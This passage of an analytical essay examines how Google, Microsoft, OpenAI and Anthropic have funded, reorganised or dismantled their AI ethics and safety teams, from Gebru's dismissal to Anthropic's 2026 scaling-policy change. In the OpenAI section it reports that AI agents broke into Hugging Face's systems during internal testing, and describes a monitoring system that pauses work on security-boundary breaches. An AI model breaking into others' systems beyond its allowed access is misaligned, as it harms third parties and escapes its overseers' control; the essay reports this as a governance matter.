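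The team deserves only part of the credit. Thousands of Google employees had recently protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company then published principles restricting its work on surveillance. Outside criticism of face recognition was also growing. The team probably had more influence because executives already had reasons to be cautious.

### The paper on large language models

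In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, systems trained on enormous amounts of writing to produce text. Two other responsible-AI teams attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's. That month she began a paper on the subject with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and a graduate student joined them.

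*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* reviewed earlier work on the energy needed to train large language models and on the difficulty of finding biases in data sets too large for anyone to check. It contained no new experiments. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, told Gebru he would learn from reading the paper.

In November an executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, received a list of objections that he could read aloud to her but not send. According to Gebru, the list contained no specific edits, and one objection was that the paper was too bleak about the technology.

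Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google revealed who had reviewed it and made its review process more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had prepared her team. She also emailed an internal list for women in her division, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* quotes her advice to colleagues to stop writing documents "because it doesn't make a difference". Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately, saying that parts of the email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

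Google maintains that Gebru resigned. Dean wrote to staff that the company respected "her decision to resign" and that the authors had submitted the paper to a conference before completing internal review, VentureBeat reported. He also said the paper "ignored too much relevant research" on reducing the problems it described, according to Fortune (2020). Gebru recalls that the paper had passed internal review. She said Google had fired her, and blamed racism, sexism and censorship. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported.

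Gebru had offered to leave later and only under certain conditions, so her immediate removal looks more like a dismissal than a resignation, but the reason for it is harder to establish. She had repeatedly challenged managers over the treatment of women and Black employees, and some colleagues found her confrontational. But the order to withdraw the paper came before her email to the list, so the email cannot explain it. Missing citations are also a weak explanation for the order, because authors can add them and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

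Employees offered Simonite two other explanations. One was that resistance to critical research increased as the research came closer to search and advertising. The other was that rival responsible-AI groups, which worked more closely with product teams, felt that Gebru was intruding on their territory. Both are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for either.

Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. According to Simonite's sources, she had used a script to search her work email for notes about alleged discrimination. Google said she had broken its security rules and taken confidential documents. Her lawyers said the company had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Her case is therefore weaker evidence than Gebru's of how Google treated critical research.

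Gebru was willing to object, so she had not been captured, but Google would not let her publish this criticism under its name and then removed her. Colleagues who stayed had reason to be more careful, which made it harder for outsiders to know whether a favourable paper from Google reflected the evidence or the author's caution.

### Tighter review and repeated moves

Google put Marian Croak, an engineering executive, in charge of its responsible-AI teams, including what remained of Gebru and Mitchell's team. She reported to Dean and wanted the field to discuss its disagreements "in a more diplomatic way", according to Fortune (2021). Bengio left for Apple. Google said it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would hire more.

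Research on sensitive or commercial subjects now required more input from lawyers and product teams. One researcher, Nicholas Carlini, complained in an internal email that lawyers had changed another paper on language models to play down the problems it described and remove references to Google's own technology. If he was right, the company influenced the content of published research without suppressing a paper or dismissing anyone. In May 2021 Google announced that language models would become more central to its search engine.

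Over the next five years, Google repeatedly moved its responsibility teams. In 2022 its Responsible Innovation team joined the compliance unit of the global affairs division. Google said this would centralise oversight of its products, but some members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its customers, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Google later broke up the team.

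DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, set up its own group in 2017 to study problems such as bias and the economic effects of automation (*DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics*, 2017). When Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in April 2023, it left responsible AI in a separate unit, according to Fortune (2023). A year later Google reversed this decision, announcing in *Building for our AI future* that responsible-AI teams would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had recently moved other responsibility teams to a central Trust and Safety group, where it was investing more in testing.

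In August 2026 Google decided to move about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which also handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September. The staff tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. AI companies tend to separate these two kinds of work.

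Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says that some members feared for their independence. They also expected to lose contact with the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, which would make it harder to work out what to investigate. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

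In 2024 Google argued that responsibility staff should be near the people who build the models, and that argument is no weaker two years later. Google may be right that scattered teams duplicate work, and a new reporting line does not by itself change a test for biological risk. But global affairs has to present the company favourably to governments, so a researcher there who finds that a chatbot harms some users will report to a division with an interest in how the finding sounds. Cornell's managers similarly counted Viseu's research as outreach, although these 90 people have far more technical responsibility than she had.

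The move was part of a larger reorganization. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced new leadership for DeepMind, and an engineer told Fortune (2026) that Google's usual response to poor performance was "to just do a huge reorg". Google may not have singled out the responsibility team, but the team's members could still lose their working relationships.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

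Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote company-wide rules, and its Ethics and Society team showed product groups how to apply them. The team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its peak in 2020. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former team member said that people would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies".

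The team invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do and discussed it during development. The game resembles the STIR conversations, except that the facilitators were colleagues. Microsoft published it as part of a larger set of tools, but Platformer does not name a product that changed because of the game.

The best-documented attempt to change a product concerned Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI system to produce pictures from written descriptions. In 2022 the team found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. In a memo, the team warned of harm to artists and, at length, of damage to Microsoft's brand. It suggested blocking living artists' names, or creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone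 who searched for the name.

Employees said that Microsoft adopted neither suggestion before launching the tool in several test countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. Both statements could be true if the company made some smaller change, but Platformer does not report what Microsoft changed. At most, the memo led to a change of design, the third step, but outsiders cannot verify that it did.

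In the month of the launch, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and transferred most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, told the team that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider because of the company's effects on society, and he declined. He said the team was not going away, and that more of its work would now happen inside product groups.

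On 6 March 2023 Montgomery told the remaining members that Microsoft was closing the team. The company was laying off 10,000 people at the time. It was also competing hard with Google and had told investors that each percentage point of the search market was worth $2 billion a year. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, asked whether the company had decided there could be too much focus on AI ethics.

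Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote its rules, but closed the team that specialised in applying them to difficult cases. Platformer counted three groups still working on AI ethics. Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for applying its principles, both in the office and in product groups. Ethicists in product groups can hear about a design before it is finished, but they answer to managers with launch dates to meet and have fewer colleagues to support them if they object.

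Members of the team said they had generally tried to support product development. Their memo on the image tool made a business case, and they did not publicly attack the company. Gebru's confrontations at Google therefore cannot fully explain why companies dismantle such teams, since a company in a hurry can also dismantle a cooperative one.

### What ethics staff told interviewers

Three interview studies suggest these problems were common in the industry. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who had taken on responsibility for ethics at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. They left out people who only did research, so their participants were closer to products than much of Google's Ethical AI team. For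 *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, including four with people who worked in machine learning but not on ethics.

Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, but difficulties arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would let the team get "in the way of somebody's product launch". Staff had better experiences when they joined a project early, but teams often consulted them after training a model, shortly before its release. Munich's ethicists had likewise arrived after the decision to build a humanoid robot.

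Many people who worked on AI ethics in companies had even less standing than the teams at Google and Microsoft. Of the 26 people in Rakova and colleagues' study, 14 worked on their initiatives alone and 11 volunteered outside their official jobs. But in several cases, volunteers found possible bias in a model that was about to go into use, and the company then created a full-time team.

Ethics staff had no authority, so they learned to present ethics as something else. One told Ali and colleagues that she avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help engineers "make a better product". Schuurbiers had got people to listen in much the same way. The tactic works well when the fair product is also the better one, but it is less useful when the company should not build the product at all. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had encountered cases where the right answer was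 to leave AI out of a feature.

**Metrics.** Technology companies judge employees by numbers such as revenue, clicks and users gained. At nearly every meeting, the ethics staff whom Metcalf and colleagues observed discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual staff reviews. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said the lack of suitable measures was one of their biggest challenges, though some thought misleading measures were worse than none.

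A doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on user engagement said that, to persuade his managers, his group had to prove the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong. The company did not ask for similar proof that the feature was harmless, so uncertainty always favoured the existing product.

The demand for numbers can also change the work. Engineers given tools for measuring fairness asked Ali and colleagues' interviewees whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%, but there was often no agreed standard. A fixed target would have told the engineers what to do, but they might then have stopped asking whom the system could harm. Viseu's database had distorted her job in a similar way.

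Since nobody had to listen to them, ethics staff relied on their own contacts and persistence. Reorganisations repeatedly broke those contacts, and one intern had three managers in three months. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to blow the whistle, without protection, if something went wrong. Ali and colleagues found that women and people from ethnic minorities often felt more pressure to speak up and faced more hostility when they did, and many interviewees mentioned Gebru.

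Rakova and colleagues also noticed signs of stress, and some of their interviewees had left their organisations within a year. The paper does not give their reasons, and people change jobs often in this industry.

All three studies rely mainly on the ethics staff's own accounts, and people with grievances may be more willing to talk. But Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the most serious disputes may be missing. They interviewed few people outside the ethics teams. One of these, a director at a large company, said he had never needed its fairness team because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias.

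The studies may also miss successes because, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. An ethicist who stops a bad product leaves less public evidence than one who loses an argument and resigns. In nanotechnology, by contrast, it was mostly the failures that went unpublished.

The interviews describe an earlier period in the industry, when ethics work was mainly about fairness in ordinary products and many ethics posts were new. They cannot show how companies treat staff who test for biological or nuclear dangers, whose warnings may be harder to dismiss. But Google's plans for its 90 responsibility staff suggest that reorganisation was still a problem in 2026.

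Participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held proposed a more drastic remedy, the power to veto an AI system without being overruled for other reasons. They wanted people at several levels to hold this power, from internal committees to board members, and they wanted protection for whistleblowers. With a veto, Microsoft's team could have held back the image tool until somebody dealt with the artists' names. The veto would not have protected the team from Montgomery's reorganisation unless somebody outside his chain of command also controlled its budget and its members' jobs.

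## OpenAI: safety teams and the resources promised to them

The ethics teams at Google and Microsoft had no guaranteed resources, but OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to one of its safety teams. The team's members were technical researchers, and one of its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever, was a co-founder of the company, its chief scientist and a board member. No embedded researcher in nanotechnology had comparable standing, so the case is a good test of whether expertise and rank protect people whose work might slow their employer down.

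### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI smarter than all humans combined. The company promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work, spread over four years. Compute, or computing power, comes mostly from graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI. Researchers have to run large models to test methods of controlling them, so a shortage of chips limits which experiments they can do.

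The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six anonymous sources who said the team had never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of computing power had held back more ambitious ideas.

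The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 5% a year or most of the total in the fourth year. At 5% a year, OpenAI would have owed the team about 4% by the time the team closed, and would have had until 2027 to provide the rest. Falling short of 20% after ten months did not in itself break the promise. The refused requests are better evidence that the team lacked support. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2% of compute. That figure is hard to compare with the promise unless it is also a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

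Closing the team also left it unclear who should receive the rest of the compute. In the summer of 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the 20% was for safety efforts across the whole company. That interpretation would let OpenAI count safety work its products would have required anyway. ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, notes that OpenAI did not specify in its statement of the commitment how or over what period to measure the compute, or how anyone could verify it.

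Leike explained his resignation publicly, saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked him and said safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They preferred testing models under development to devising theories for controlling future ones. This is reasonable, since nobody can test a method on a system that does not exist. But they did not address the missing compute in their reply, as Kahn reports it, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

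The team's loss of influence explains the closure better than ordinary reorganisation does. Both leaders had already left, one of them over the company's priorities, and the refusals had started well before that. There is some evidence for reorganisation, since OpenAI kept the remaining staff and planned to fold their work into its broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024).

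It is less certain when the shortage of compute began. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage became worse afterwards, because nobody else on the team had enough political capital to argue for more compute. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. That account is more discouraging for safety staff of ordinary rank, because it would mean the team was short of compute even while a founder and board member led it.

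Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, and Sutskever founded his own company. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder who worked on alignment, went to Anthropic that August. Fortune (2024) named seven other researchers who had left by then.

### The price of criticism

The departures also brought OpenAI's exit agreements to public attention. Employees who left had to sign a promise not to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused would lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, and OpenAI could take back the equity of those who signed and broke the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company's leaders to handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign.

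After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and he offered to correct the agreements. That summer he wrote that the company had voided the terms in May for current and former employees.

The threat of losing equity could keep people quiet even if nobody carried it out. Several of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared for their equity. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders also could not tell whether a silent former employee was content or bound by the agreement. Silence from people who left before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had no complaints.

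Two former employees said that many people, including some who were not leaders, had made about $10 million from selling shares back through the company (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). Withdrawing the terms protected the shares people had already earned, but employees can still lose future shares if the company dismisses them. Viseu worried about criticising Cornell even though she had only an ordinary salary at stake.

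### AGI Readiness, economic research and mission alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as a person at most tasks. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving to do independent policy research, and OpenAI moved the team's members to other groups. In a farewell essay, Brundage wrote that no leading laboratory, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either.

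He said he left because he wanted more independence and more time for his own research topics, and because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. But he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write the company's policies. The team closed because its head chose to leave and its work could move elsewhere, which suggests ordinary reorganisation. His complaint about publishing is evidence against that, since a policy researcher who cannot publish loses much of his influence.

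OpenAI's economists had belonged to Brundage's team and now worked under the company's new chief economist. They studied how AI affects jobs and the economy, so their work was closer to that of the embedded social scientists than any other work at OpenAI. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that one of them, Tom Cunningham, had resigned that September and had told colleagues that the group was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Unnamed sources told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects.

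Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them, because it was a leading actor in the world. OpenAI said it had broadened the group's work. Kwon's argument would justify doing more than research, but not withholding results. Outsiders have few other ways to learn how people use ChatGPT at work. If they suspect that OpenAI holds back unfavourable findings, they have less reason to believe the favourable ones.

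The dispute is evidence that OpenAI's economics group lost influence over publication, although much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. OpenAI did not close the group, and it did not need to dismiss anyone to reduce the group's influence. Cornell's managers had likewise kept Viseu on while steering her towards work that suited them.

In September 2024, Altman announced another team, led by Joshua Achiam, to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In early 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred the team's seven members to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". According to dev.ua, OpenAI described the team as a support unit that explained the mission to employees and the public, and said the whole company now did this work.

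That explanation is plausible, because the team was small and does not seem to have had any say over models. Achiam left in July 2026 after nearly nine years. AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) reports that he told staff no single incident had led him to leave and that he would continue working on safe AI outside the major laboratories. None of this is strong evidence of a dispute, but the company no longer had a team whose main job was to remind it of its public purpose.

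### Who can delay a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now gives safety staff a formal procedure to rely on. It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" ability in one of them needs adequate safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" ability, which could create an unprecedented kind of threat, needs them even during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

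Staff test each new model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Any employee can report a suspected violation or ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice.

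The advisory group therefore has no veto, and OpenAI tells it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The company may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. If OpenAI does this, it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

The board committee has more power. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays, but he would not say whether it had ever done so.

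These powers do little for staff who work on societal impact, because the framework covers only severe harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An economist who found that a model was slowly eliminating jobs could not use the framework to delay the model. The 2025 version also dropped persuasion as a category and left it to other policies.

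The framework is voluntary, but the law has added some outside pressure. The European Union's AI Act requires leading AI companies to have a policy of this kind (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with European and Californian rules. It covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, though it describes the company's approach to this risk as exploratory. It also sets a lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI may not deploy the model without further safeguards.

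### Reorganisation in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one vice president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The new vice president, Mia Glaese, reports to the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. The merger put safety staff closer to the people who build the models, while Google was about to move some of its safety staff out of its AI laboratory. But it also meant that an executive responsible for research progress would be the first to hear objections from OpenAI's safety staff.

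A few weeks later OpenAI confirmed that during internal testing its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At the end of the month, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all reported to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that OpenAI had assigned these subjects to separate senior staff.

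The timing looks bad, and dividing the team's work may leave nobody with a view of all the risks. Dylan Scandinaro had run the team for only about five months before moving to a narrower job on self-improving AI. But nobody appears to have lost a job, and specialists who sit with the engineers may find problems that a central team would miss. The Next Web points out that warnings to a central team can also be recorded and then ignored. On balance, the evidence suggests that this was an ordinary reorganisation, mainly because OpenAI slowed down its next model soon afterwards.

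Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and the Financial Times reported in August that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had quietly left after less than a year. Neither Forlini nor Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports a dispute over safety behind Heidecke's or Bakalar's exit. The company also lost leaders outside safety, the heads of revenue and of special projects, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of products, but by then he had joined a competitor.

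### The delay of Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, four days after the large run restarted. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers at first.

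This delay belongs on the fifth step of the scale, a project stopped or delayed, and it is better documented than Google's limits on face recognition. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not say how much of the improvement came from the delay and how much from work already under way.

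It is harder to say how much credit the safety staff deserve. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The company had just suffered an embarrassing failure, members of Congress were demanding answers, and a model that attacks other companies' computers also endangers its owner. Safety staff therefore had strong commercial arguments on their side.

OpenAI also interpreted its rule generously. In July critics had told Fortune that the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed the Critical threshold, which would have required a halt. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to revise the document before any model reached that level, yet it was still planning the revision on 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra had reached it. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that these controls were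 the safeguards its rule required, but nobody outside the company had the power to decide whether they were.

The new monitoring system gives some staff more direct authority. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They can therefore interrupt a training run without first persuading an executive, but this power does not extend to decisions about releasing a model.

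Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) of the work it covers. This happens to match the percentage promised in 2023, but it is a share of the monitored work's compute, not of the company's total. The added compute is used to watch present models, the kind of safety work Altman and Brockman had favoured when Leike left. OpenAI seems more willing to commit resources to safety work that addresses dangers to its current operations than to research that prepares for future dangers.

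In September OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting such problems, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before reinforcement learning on any leading model could continue. The company was still working on a framework for this documentation, and in November it published a further outline of its safeguards from training to release. The requirement would resemble Stanford's ethics review, but Stanford's panel was separate from the projects it reviewed, while OpenAI would be judging its own documentation for a training run it wanted to continue.

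## Anthropic: societal-impact and safety staff inside the company

Anthropic employs social scientists to study how its AI, Claude, affects people, and their position is the closest current counterpart to Viseu's at Cornell. It also employs safety staff, and until February 2026 its own rules could have required it to stop developing a model because of their test results. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though some former staff also mentioned personal conflicts. A company with that history should be a good place for people who raise concerns.

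### The Societal Impacts team

*It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had nine members in December 2025, in a company of more than 2,000 people. The team, led by Deep Ganguli, had published research on AI's economic effects, persuasiveness, discrimination and risks to elections. Ganguli described his job as finding "inconvenient truths" that technology companies have reasons not to publicise, and sharing them with both Anthropic's leaders and the public. The Verge, which published the article, found no direct counterpart to the team at OpenAI, Meta or other large competitors.

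The team's nine people were less than half a percent of the staff, but Viseu had worked alone. The team can also see how people use the technology, which no embedded researcher in nanotechnology could do on this scale. Its software, Anthropic Insights, finds patterns across many conversations and is designed to protect users' privacy. In one study, the team analysed millions of interactions with AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, to learn how much freedom people gave the agents and whether the agents' actions were risky. In another, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. By contrast, the staff at Cornell balked when Viseu suggested asking users which machines they found difficult.

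It is much less clear what the company does with the answers. On its page *Societal Impacts*, Anthropic says it turns the team's findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. Such changes would belong on the third step of the five-step scale, but the page gives no examples. A summary of Decoder's podcast episode *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025), however, describes the team as publishing potentially damning research but struggling to make sure that its findings directly influence products.

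Both accounts could be true if product groups act on some findings and ignore others. Anthropic could clear up much of the uncertainty by listing a few findings alongside the changes that followed. It could include this list in the hundreds of pages it already publishes about its models.

The team is useful to Anthropic even when nobody acts on its research. Field thought it had contributed, perhaps more than any other team, to the company's reputation as the "safe" AI company. In her foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, illustrated the benefits of AI with answers from the survey of 81,000 users, including one from a worker in Colombia who had gained time to cook with their mother. The survey's respondents also included a technical support specialist in the United States whose employer had wanted to replace them with AI. Quoting happy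 customers in a passage about benefits is normal, but the foreword shows how a company can use critical research for publicity without suppressing any of it.

### Publishing bad news

Anthropic publishes some findings that a company might prefer to keep quiet. *Scenarios for our Economic Future* presents a model of the American economy in 2030, built by the company's economics team. Unemployment stays within its historical range in the scenarios with moderate growth, but knowledge workers face worse wages and job prospects in those with unprecedented growth. Many of Anthropic's customers are knowledge workers or employ them.

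Anthropic has also studied its own workforce. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the company was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions as its use of AI agents grew. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. That should worry anyone who relies on human oversight of AI, and Anthropic published it ten days before filing the prospectus for its public share offering.

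These publications compare well with the record of OpenAI, which has reportedly been reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. But they also partly serve Anthropic's interests. The employment study also found that staff wrote more code and closed more sales with AI, and a forecast that AI will transform the economy gives investors reason to think the product is powerful. In the scenarios, society becomes much richer, and the remaining problem of sharing the gains falls mostly to governments. A harder test would be a finding that a profitable feature of Claude harms its users, because the obvious remedy would cost Anthropic money.

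### The Anthropic Institute

In 2026 Anthropic combined the team with Economic Research and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what AI systems can do, to form the Anthropic Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder whose new title is Head of Public Benefit, leads the institute. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank* put the combined staff at about 30 and named early recruits including the economist Anton Korinek and Zoe Hitzig, who had worked at OpenAI.

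By November the company had more than 5,000 employees. Thirty people would be about 0.6% of them, although the institute may have grown since its launch. That is similar to Guston's estimate of the share of the American nanotechnology budget that went to societal research, though headcount and spending are different measures.

Anthropic says the institute's goal is to tell the world what the company is learning about the challenges of powerful AI and to work with outsiders on the risks. *Anthropic Societal Impacts team*, an earlier description by Civic Tech Field Guide, emphasised the team's close work with the company's policy and safeguards teams. The new arrangement may protect researchers' time and their freedom to publish, and a founder can get other executives to listen. It could also leave the researchers further from the people who train Claude. In this respect the institute resembles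 the Arizona centre, although the company it studies pays for it.

### How test results became a rule

Safety staff had a more formal route to influence through the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic introduced in September 2023 to limit catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy defined AI Safety Levels, which were levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it had to pause development and deployment.

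In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, so it released the model under the stricter third level of safeguards. The safety tests clearly contributed to this change of procedure, which is the third step of the scale.

Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether the safeguards were sufficient, and informed the board before going ahead. The staff who ran the tests did not make that decision, but the rule gave them considerable leverage, because an executive who wanted to proceed had to dispute their result, provide the safeguards or change the policy.

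### The change of February 2026

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in the version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as a more flexible set of responses. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy includes recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and regular risk reports, with provisions for external review.

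One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, defended the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible.

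The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development and faster development becomes a reason to weaken them further.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a careful company that stops may leave the most powerful models to less careful ones. But it is in tension with the company's own theory of how it does good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that responsible practices spread because competitors copy them. GovAI notes that policies of this kind served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Others who copy Anthropic's good practices may also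 copy its decision to drop one.

Safety staff mainly lost leverage. A worrying test result still goes into a risk assessment, and leaders may still act on it, but they are no longer committed to a pause. The episode also showed that the old rule was weak, because the company could rewrite it before it became expensive to follow.

### The November statement and the delays

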